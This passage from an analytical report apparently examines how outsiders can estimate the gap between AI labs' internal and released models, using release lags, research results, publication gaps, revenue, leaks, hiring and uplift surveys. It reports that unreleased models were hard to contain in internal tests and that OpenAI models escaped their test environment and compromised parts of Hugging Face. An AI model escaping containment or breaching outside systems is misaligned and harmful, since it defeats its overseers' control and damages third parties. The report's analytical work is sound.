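Three months after the Model 2 disclosure, insiders described a much larger gap. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24), Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

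Neither company denied the gap in its published reply. OpenAI cited its new safety requirements. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests.

Mills gives no scores, so readers have to guess what "far more powerful" means. An ordinary lag between training and release could explain the description. Anthropic's best public model scored 174 on the ECI that month. With a lag of three to four months and a pace of 24 points a year, the formula would put its internal frontier at 180 to 182. Fable 5.2 had beaten the previous public record by only 5 points, so employees could honestly call a lead of 6 to 8 points large. The people most worried about a model are also probably the most willing to talk to a reporter. They may judge its power by the abilities that worry them, such as hacking,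 where its lead could be bigger than on a general index.

The report's date is more informative than the adjective. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only about two weeks earlier, and a lab that works on one model at a time should have little in reserve so soon after a launch. If the sources were right, Anthropic already had the next model working when it launched Fable 5.2. That would mean the release lag was longer than the interval between models, and that the gap no longer falls to near zero after a launch.

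The sources also described a debate over whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. If a lab did that, the gap between its internal and released models would grow for as long as it kept improving the internal ones. Past release lags could not be used to estimate that gap, because the internal models would never be released.

### Models missing from the data

Analysts can measure release lags only for models that labs have released. This biases the estimate even when a lab eventually releases everything, because the models with the longest lags are the last to enter the data.

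Suppose a lab steadily produces two kinds of model in equal numbers and releases one kind after 2 months and the other after 10. The average lag is 6 months. An analyst who studies only models trained in the past half year will find just the fast ones, and will report an average of 2 months. But the models that are hidden at any given moment are mostly slow ones, because each of those stays hidden five times as long:

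share of slow models among the hidden ones = 10 / (10 + 2) = 83%

The average lag of the hidden models is therefore 0.83 × 10 + 0.17 × 2 ≈ 8.6 months, more than four times what the analyst found. If the lab then held back more of its models, the analyst would see fewer releases, but the recent data would still show lags of 2 months.

Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They treat the time those patients have already survived as a minimum, which works because they know how many patients there are. An analyst could have treated Astra the same way in September 2026, since OpenAI had already said the model existed. The method fails for a model that nobody outside the lab knows about.

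Hidden models sometimes become known by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised parts of the AI platform Hugging Face. Mills describes the models involved as unreleased, and Axios reports that Astra wasn't among them, so OpenAI had at least one unreleased model besides Astra that summer. Employees also sometimes reveal hidden models, as they did with Anthropic's ChatGPT-level model of 2022. These cases show that the usual lists of lags between training and release omit some models, but not how many.

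An analyst can reduce the bias by using only models trained more than a year ago, since a lab has probably released by then whatever it is going to release. This doesn't help with models like Model 2, which never get a release date. It also bases the analysis on the labs' older release practices. In December 2026, the rule would exclude Mythos Preview, Astra and every other model trained since the labs began to hold back their best systems over cybersecurity.

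## Research results, gaps in publication and the pace of product releases

Labs sometimes announce a result from a model they haven't released. The result sets a lower bound on the lab's internal capability, because on the day of the result the lab had a system that could do the task at least once. The model may be capable of more, and the lab may have better models that it hasn't mentioned. To estimate the gap between internal and public models, an analyst also needs the date when a public model could first do the same thing.

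### Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high school students, with six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems within the time limits, without internet access or other tools. Three former medalists graded its proofs and gave it 35 of 42 points, the cutoff for a gold medal. OpenAI said it didn't plan to release a model this good at mathematics for several months.

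Public models looked far weaker. That week MathArena, which tests models on new contest problems before they can enter training data, gave the leading ones the same six problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 13 points, short of the 19 needed for bronze, even though MathArena let each model choose the best of 32 drafts.

The date when public models caught up depends on how much help they are allowed. Within days, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the same five problems if a program made it check and correct its proofs repeatedly, with short hints on two of them. By that standard there was hardly any gap. On November 27 DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a downloadable model that solved five of the six problems in DeepSeek's own tests. Measured to that date, the gap was a little over four months, or about 5 ECI points at 15 points a year. The true gap may have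 been longer, because solutions to the 2025 problems had been online for months and could have entered the model's training data.

### Two refutations of one hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. In 1999, two computer scientists proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so no method would be fundamentally better than trying every choice. Many proofs that other problems are hard depended on this hypothesis.

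OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the new running time. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is:

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks toward zero as n grows, contrary to the hypothesis. OpenAI supplied a proof of a slightly weaker bound, written in Lean so that a computer can check each step.

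Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which states that an internal research model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. This date makes the result much more useful to an analyst because it moves the lower bound on Anthropic's internal frontier back by eleven days. Claude Fable 5.2 took the ECI record 24 days after the discovery. The research model may have been an early version of Fable 5.2, or a stronger model that Anthropic still hasn't released. Giving Fable 5.2 the same problem wouldn't settle the question, because a model with web access can now look up the answer.

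Two labs that solve the same famous problem at about the same time probably have similar capabilities in this field. Announcing solutions at about the same time is weaker evidence of this. Anthropic had held its result for eleven days and published it right after OpenAI did, so OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic's.

The refutation also shows that a difficult result may give little practical power. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction in the formula is 0.97 for a million variables, so the method saves almost nothing. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. A rival government shouldn't conclude from the proof that OpenAI can solve real 3-SAT problems faster than anyone else.

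### The cryptography statement

In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic findings and the methods behind them. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that outsiders can easily check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers keys. A modest speedup like the one for AES is harder to check. A Lean proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem matches the intended claim.

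In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods, give the exact dates of discovery, or include anything outsiders could run.

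The discovery is hard to place on a timeline because it is dated only to "recent months", which could mean two months ago or six. At 24 points a year, the lab would have gained 4 points since a discovery made two months ago and 12 points since one made six months ago.

The capability very likely exists. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that two competitors signed the statement, and that three days earlier the National Security Agency (NSA) had called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. How serious the weaknesses are is much less clear. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they and the government were trying to calm people after a week of alarming warnings and falling cryptocurrency prices. The companies' own upgrade schedules are probably better evidence. Both had planned to move their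 systems to newer cryptography over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Such a move is expensive, and a company would be unlikely to rush it over a flaw it thought would stay theoretical, although both may also be following the NSA's advice.

Outsiders will find it harder to measure this capability. Both companies are adding safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A public model may therefore refuse a problem it could have solved, and a tester who counts the refusal as a failure will overestimate the capability gap between internal and public models.

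### What a feat leaves out

Labs disclose different details about each result. The table also includes OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which answered a 90-year-old question about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down.

| Feat | Problems attempted | Cost | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad (OpenAI) | 6 | Not disclosed | None during the contest |
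| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | All open Millennium Prize problems and a few others | Millions of dollars | Disputed |
| 3-SAT (Anthropic) | Not disclosed | 14 million output tokens | None for the core algorithm |
| Cryptography (both) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Labs announce their successes, so judging a model's capability also requires knowing how many problems it attempted. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model and, unusually, the number of problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts that number at about 4,000, with results in 372 groups. The success rate is therefore about 9%, consistent with Fortnow's remark in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the model solved under a tenth of the problems OpenAI gave it. For an earlier batch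 of ten solutions, outsiders had only a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on in a post on a social network for mathematicians.

The S-shaped curve behind the ECI shows how much the missing number can change an estimate. Ten solutions from 500 problems is a success rate of 2%, and ten from 20 problems is 50%. For equally hard problems, the difference in capability is:

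[ln(0.50 / 0.50) − ln(0.02 / 0.98)] / a = 3.9 / a

With the slope of 0.2 used earlier, which is also invented, that comes to 19 points, or almost ten months of progress at 24 points a year. An analyst who saw only the ten solutions couldn't tell the two models apart.

The amount of computing varies even more. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026). A month later, the average result in the October release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Whether failed attempts used as much as successful ones can't be determined from OpenAI's average. If they did, each solved problem took the equivalent of about 4,000 / 372 × 3 = 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, counting the failures.

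Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm may have cost about $140 to produce. That is the price of 14 million output tokens at $10 per million, the rate that overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026) lists for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol Pro. The internal model may well cost ten times as much to run, and the figure probably leaves out other problems on which the model failed. Still, the difference between $140 and millions of dollars changes what a rival should expect, because a lab can repeat a $140 effort thousands of times but has to choose million-dollar projects carefully.

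Human help is the hardest of these to judge from outside. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent. It is less clear how much human help went into the Navier–Stokes result. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had a breakthrough on August 15. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer. If it had been, the result would partly reflect the two mathematicians' work.

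A feat in mathematics also doesn't show how good a model is at anything else. GPT-6 Astra's ECI score is 6 points higher in mathematics than in software, so an analyst who judged it by its proofs would overestimate its value for programming by several months of progress. Proofs are also unusually easy for a computer to check, so a lab can train a model on them and discard its mistakes, but most research can't be checked this way.

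### Flyorov and the missing papers

A lab that announces nothing also leaves a trace if outsiders had reason to expect an announcement. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited the university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and he wanted to see how Western physicists had responded. The journals contained no response and no other new work on nuclear fission. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were keeping the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

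His inference was strong because physicists had published so much before. About 100 papers on fission appeared in 1939 alone. If papers arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is:

P(no papers) = e^(−expected number)

Suppose Flyorov expected ten papers in the issues he looked through. The chance of finding none by luck was about 1 in 22,000. But physicists might also have stopped publishing because they had moved to radar or other war work. If that had a 20% chance of emptying the journals, the likelihood ratio for a secret bomb project is at most 1 / 0.2 = 5, however many papers are missing. A ratio of 5 would raise a 30% chance of a bomb project to 68%.

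Flyorov was right about the secrecy, but he couldn't have learned from the journals how far the Americans had come. In 1940, a committee of American scientists had started persuading journals to hold back fission papers, before the United States committed to building a bomb. Soviet spies in Britain had supplied more detailed reports in 1941, so his letter may have mattered less to Stalin's decision than the story suggests.

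### Silence from labs that publish little

AI labs publish much less about their methods than physicists did in 1939. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training compute. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the criteria also changed.

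Labs still publish a lot. OpenAI's publication list has six entries from October 26 to November 6, 2026, none of which is about how to train a stronger model. They cover a biology benchmark, a benchmark for everyday tasks, security flaws in Linux, the use of AI in engineering, the monitoring of misaligned models, and the results that included the 3-SAT algorithm.

Flyorov's method provides very little evidence of a hidden breakthrough in training methods. If a lab normally publishes one important paper on them a year, the expected number in six months is 0.5, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.5), or 61%, even if nothing has changed. A six-month gap therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6, which would raise the probability of a hidden breakthrough from 20% to no more than 29%.

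Silence is more informative when a lab has been publishing often. OpenAI released large mathematical results on September 8, October 6 and October 26, about one batch every 24 days. At that rate, an analyst would expect 2.5 batches in 60 days and would see none only 8% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of up to 12. But silence could also have an innocent explanation. TechSpot reports that an advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI had helped assemble, asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. OpenAI declined, but if it later agreed, the results would stop without any change in its internal capability.

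A publication gap limited to one subject might be a better sign. If a lab kept publishing proofs in geometry and number theory but suddenly stopped publishing any with uses in cryptography, neither general secrecy nor the mathematicians' request would explain the difference. After the December statement, even that pattern would be ambiguous, because both companies have said openly that they restrict such findings.

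### How often labs release models, and how much better they are

OpenAI has released models quickly in the second half of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on September 1 OpenAI promised a broad release of GPT-6 Astra soon, and that the model had launched by September 9. GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed on September 22, then GPT-6.1 Sol, then GPT-6.2 Sol Pro on November 17. In early December, OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, listed 59 OpenAI models.

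The count alone is nearly useless for estimating progress, because releases differ in size:

pace = releases per year × average rise in the lab's best public score

If a lab starts releasing its improvements monthly instead of saving them for a yearly launch, its output looks much faster even though its research continues at the same pace. Twelve releases in a year that each raise the lab's best score by 2 points add 24 points, the same as three releases that each raise it by 8. A cheaper or faster version may not raise the best score at all.

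The size of the improvement between releases can also mislead. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced its Olympiad result. OpenAI had designed the model partly to be cheap to run, and the public had already received much of the improvement since GPT-4 through o1 and o3, but many commentators saw the modest improvement as evidence that AI progress was slowing. Astra's more recent launch also revealed little about what the lab had not released. By September 5, within days of that launch, agents running an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and ClawBeat quotes OpenAI describing that model as "significantly more capable" than Astra.

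Large software projects that finish quickly seem to be more direct evidence of a strong internal model. In the fall of 2025, four OpenAI engineers used an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex to build the Android version of the company's Sora video app in 28 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex publicly that November, so an outsider who inferred a secret model from the speed would have been right for a few weeks at most. A year later, OpenAI's automated system found and patched 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that could give an attacker greater control of a computer, but the announcement alone doesn't show whether the work required a hidden model.

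A lab's fast output can be due to its public models, which other companies can also use. An analyst can correct for this by comparing the lab with software companies that use only its public products. In a hypothetical case where the lab now finishes similar projects 3 times as fast as a year ago and those companies finish theirs 2.5 times as fast, hidden models account for a factor of at most 3 / 2.5 = 1.2. The lab may also have hired more engineers or moved them from other work, which would reduce the factor further.

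Competition directly affects release dates. Axios notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both aiming for potentially record-breaking stock market listings while OpenAI prepared to release Astra. A company about to sell shares has reason to release products sooner and to spread its improvements over more launches. Suppose an analyst thinks a burst of releases is 70% likely if the lab has a model six months ahead of its public one, and 50% likely if it has only the usual small lead. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, so seeing a burst would raise a 20% belief in the larger lead to only 26%.

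### Revenue

Sales depend partly on what a model can do, and companies report them more regularly than training compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses revenue as one of three ways to predict when AI could replace a leading lab's human programmers. It compares the ECI with the annualized revenue of the leading developer and finds that revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points:

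revenue = earlier revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

The group then guesses how much the leading lab would earn once it had such an AI, and the curve gives the corresponding ECI score. An analyst can also use the relationship in reverse:

points gained = 15 × log₁₀(revenue / earlier revenue)

A doubling of revenue would correspond to 4.5 points. The group expects the leading lab's revenue to grow by a factor of 5 to 7 a year, which would correspond to 10 to 13 points.

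Revenue can change for reasons other than capability. The AI Futures Project itself mentions the share of computing power that serves customers and the profit margin on it. If a lab short of chips raises the share it uses for customers from 40% to 60%, it can sell 1.5 times as much of the same model, and the formula would wrongly show a gain of 2.6 points. Lower prices could have the opposite effect. The group also warns that the true relationship may not be exponential.

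The relationship between revenue and capability would be hard to maintain at the pace Anthropic's models seem to have reached. At 29 points a year, the rate dprkay used, revenue would have to grow 86-fold annually. Customers can't adopt a product that quickly, and no lab could find enough chips to serve them. An analyst who relied on revenue would therefore underestimate capability during the kind of acceleration that outsiders most want to detect.

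Customers pay for public models, so a lab that keeps its best model internal earns nothing from it directly. If the lab also takes chips away from customers to run research agents, its revenue may fall while its internal models improve. Revenue is also far too noisy to show a small lead. Even if Anthropic had sold Model 2, that model's 1.5-point advantage over Mythos 5 would have predicted only 26% more revenue.

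### Leaks, anonymous models and rumors

Some traces are accidental. On March 26, 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of Claude Mythos in a publicly searchable data store. In the draft, Anthropic called it the most powerful model it had built, and the company confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for about a month. The company announced Mythos Preview twelve days after the report, so the leak let outsiders learn of the model about four weeks after staff began using it, instead of about six. Because a draft announcement is marketing, it is better evidence that a model exists than of how good it is.

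Labs also put unreleased models on public test sites under false names. In late April 2024 a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its answers were good enough that people speculated it was a new OpenAI model. Two variants appeared in early May. On May 13 OpenAI released GPT-4o, and one of its researchers confirmed that the company had been testing a version of GPT-4o on the site.

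Anonymous models are the only hidden ones that outsiders can test themselves. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a lead in rating points converts to a chance of winning:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

A 60-point lead means users prefer the model 59% of the time, though they are mostly judging ordinary conversation. A lab has little reason to put a model on the site unless it plans to sell the model soon. Such a test gives outsiders a couple of weeks' notice of the next product, but it would not have shown them a model like Model 2, which Anthropic didn't intend to release.

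Rumors can reveal work that a lab has no plans to disclose, but they lose detail as they spread. In the account that Willison quotes, OpenAI heard on September 1, 2026 that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and this helped prompt the effort that solved Navier–Stokes four days later. According to Buckmaster, the rumor was about the project with Alpöge, in which the two had made heavy use of Claude and of OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. An analyst who heard only that a researcher at Anthropic had solved a famous problem could easily have credited the result to a secret Anthropic model, when the two mathematicians had reached it largely with a competitor's product.

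## Hiring, spending and staff surveys as signs of automated research

A lab's hiring and spending should reflect how much of its everyday research is done by AI, which a result like the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't show. As AI takes over research and development tasks, a lab needs fewer people for them and more computing power to run the AI. Labs also ask their staff how much faster they work with AI, and some of the answers become public.

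### What hiring can show

Chan and colleagues suggest counting AI researchers by team and seniority, and leaving out anyone who builds products or works in sales, law or operations. A lab with fast-growing revenue may hire thousands of people for those jobs, which would hide any change in the number of researchers. Outsiders can make rough counts from LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements, but these don't reliably show which team a person works on.

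A lab's mix of jobs may change before its total headcount does. Coding agents are best at the kind of well-specified tasks that labs used to give junior engineers, so a lab may first stop recruiting at that level. It may also advertise for people to direct agents and check their work. Chan and colleagues expect researchers to spend less time writing code and running experiments, and more time instructing AI systems and reviewing and debugging their output. Computing budgets per researcher should rise too. The performance gap between researchers who use AI well and those who don't may widen, and this could partly show up in salaries.

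A change in the mix of jobs a lab advertises is detectable only if the lab advertises enough of them. Suppose junior positions fall from 30% to 15% of a lab's research advertisements. With 200 advertisements in each period, the fall is 3.6 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 40 in each period, it is only 1.6 times the standard error. Even a clear fall can have other causes. Chan and colleagues mention funding cycles, the labor market and changes of strategy, and experienced people may also have become easier to recruit.

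### Why headcount can rise before it falls

Automation can make a lab want more researchers for a time. Chan and colleagues cite work by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who expect human labor to become more valuable before full automation. While a few tasks still need people, such as choosing the overall direction of research, those tasks limit how much the lab can do, and AI lets each researcher spend more time on them. If the AI's part of the work takes up no human time, then:

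output per researcher = 1 / (1 − share of the work that AI does)

| Share of the work that AI does | Output per researcher |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 100% | No researcher needed |

Suppose a researcher costs a lab $1 million a year and produces work worth $1.5 million. Once AI does 80% of the work, the same researcher produces work worth $7.5 million, and the lab has a strong reason to hire more. It would keep hiring until it ran short of good ideas or of computing power for experiments. Once AI can also do the remaining 20%, another researcher would add no value.

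Growing headcount is weak evidence against automation. If an analyst gives a heavily automated lab an 80% chance of continuing to hire and any other lab a 90% chance, continued hiring has a likelihood ratio of 0.89. That would lower a 30% belief in heavy automation to 28%. A fall in headcount would have a ratio of 2 and raise the belief to 46%, but it would probably come late.

### The capital share of research spending

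Spending could show the change earlier. Chan and colleagues define the capital share as:

capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100%

Total R&D spending includes staff, computing and everything else. Computing's share of that total should rise as AI does more of the work. The table shows a hypothetical lab's spending in one year and three scenarios for the next.

| | R&D computing | Staff and other costs | Capital share |
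|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $6 billion | $2 billion | 75% |
| Research agents do more of the work | $12 billion | $2 billion | 86% |
| The lab trains a much larger model | $12 billion | $2 billion | 86% |
| Agents do more of the work and staff pay doubles | $12 billion | $4 billion | 75% |

The share is the same whether the lab spends the extra $6 billion on research agents or on a bigger training run. Spending on internal inference would distinguish the two cases, but labs don't publish it. In the last row, automation leaves no trace because researchers have become more valuable and the lab has to pay them more. A 30% rise in chip rents alone would raise the first year's share from 75% to 80%. Chan and colleagues add that a lab may simply be wasting computing power.

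Companies that sell shares in the United States report their total R&D expense, but to calculate the capital share, an outsider also needs to know how much of it went to computing. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure for customers and research in the third quarter of 2026. If 60% went to research, as it reportedly did in 2025, R&D computing came to $5.9 billion. With another $1 billion for research staff and other costs, a figure invented for this example, the capital share would be 86%, and with $2 billion it would be 75%. If only 40% of the computing spending went to research, the two results would be 80% and 66%. An outsider working from assumptions like these couldn't detect a ten-point rise from one year to the next.

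For financial years that begin after December 15, 2026, a new US accounting rule will require listed companies to state how much of each main expense is employee pay. These figures could be misleading in the year a lab goes public, because companies often record several years of share-based pay at once when they list. That would make the capital share fall suddenly even if the lab's research methods had not changed.

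### What METR's experiments found

Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a stated kind of work, is a more direct measure than hiring or spending, and experiments can measure it without relying on anyone's opinion. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. METR (2026) began a second experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. A change in working time converts to uplift as follows:

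uplift = 1 / (1 + change in time)

| Group | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

AI slowed the developers down in the first experiment and probably sped them up in the second, though both of the later results are also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the later figures underestimate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Others worked on something else while an agent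 was running, which made their hours hard to count.

Measured uplift can be much too low if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose AI makes 70% of a developer's work 1.1 times as fast and the other 30% five times as fast. The true uplift is 1 / (0.7/1.1 + 0.3/5) = 1.4, but the measured uplift will be 1.1 if the developer submits only the first kind of task.

The results are at best a lower bound on a lab's uplift today, because the developers used tools that anyone could buy in 2025, while a lab's staff have stronger models and far more computing power to run them. Better models also make the experiment harder to repeat, since fewer people will agree to work without them.

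### What staff surveys measure

Surveys are cheaper, and a lab can survey its own researchers, but the answers depend heavily on the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

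The difference arises partly because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher may have an agent spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. That counts as a huge gain in speed, but the researcher would never have spent a week on it. Value is the better measure for estimating how fast a lab's research moves.

Even the answers about value may be too high. In METR's first experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who knew this, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

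Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, cites employee surveys in which coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The figure of 4 is the geometric mean of answers from April 2026. METR notes that earlier surveys, for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had fewer than 20 respondents each, and that one for Mythos Preview was a Slack poll of 130 people.

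Anthropic also used a survey to support its claim that Opus 4.6 was far from automating research. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the answers provide little evidence about the risk. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Anthropic had also told respondents that it would use the survey to decide whether the model belonged at a higher risk level, and its heading for the key questions referred to capabilities it didn't expect to see soon.

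Five of the 16 respondents (31%) initially chose a higher option rather than call the replacement unlikely. With so few respondents, the 95% interval around that share runs from 14% to 56%. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can also bias the result in one direction.

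METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on outside evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use. The two kinds of survey probably err in opposite directions, because people tend to overstate how much AI speeds up their own work, while the survey on replacing researchers encouraged employees to understate what AI can do. METR recommends asking managers about the value of their teams' work, with larger samples and neutral wording.

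### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Labs also publish how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50% of new code at Google. These shares are weak evidence of speed. An 80% share could mean that total output is five times as high, if people write as much code as before and AI adds four times that amount, or that output is unchanged, if AI only replaces code that people would have typed.

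Output per person is more useful. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa estimated what this meant for research, using a standard economic formula:

researcher uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the result is 8^0.5, or 2.8; it would be 1.9 at 30% of their time and 4.3 at 70%. The formula assumes that researchers can partly make up for scarce thinking time with more code, for example by testing ten ideas instead of choosing the best two. Kwa found that the estimate barely changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work.

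The estimate is more sensitive to how much the extra code is worth. AI tends to write longer code for the same function. In METR's first experiment, developers with AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Using a central value of 1.83, an eightfold increase in lines becomes a 4.4-fold increase after adjusting for length, and the uplift falls to 2.1. Researchers also use agents to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. If half of the remaining code were worthless, the uplift would be 1.5. Kwa thought the uplift was probably above 2, but some colleagues at METR gave these objections more weight.

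Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested this rule of thumb:

R&D speed-up = (increase in research labor)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

Holding computing power constant isolates the effect of AI assistance. The 4-fold coding uplift in Anthropic's survey then implies a researcher uplift of 4^0.5 = 2 and an R&D speed-up of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Kwa's estimate of 2.8 implies an R&D speed-up of 1.8. A company's engineers can therefore code four times as fast while its research as a whole is less than twice as fast.

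Greenblatt's estimates were lower. Lifland and colleagues cite a private estimate of 1.7 for research labor, which the rule converts to a speed-up of 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The speedup from AI that Anthropic reports has moved closer to a doubling. In April 2026, the company said AI was well short of producing a lasting doubling in its pace of progress. In August, it said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

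The version Anthropic showed METR was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the company had already passed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

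The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters because Anthropic's early warning threshold concerns a doubling. Readers of the public statement couldn't tell whether the true figure was 1.3 or 1.97. When a company reports only that it is below its own threshold, the analyst learns an upper limit on the company's central estimate and very little else. The change in wording since April was probably the better clue.

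### Extrapolating uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used uplift to forecast when an AI would reach what the group calls the Automated Coder level. At that point the leading lab would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group assumed that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. (Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference.) The formulas are:

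future uplift = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(months / doubling time)

months to the target = doubling time × log₂[(target − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]
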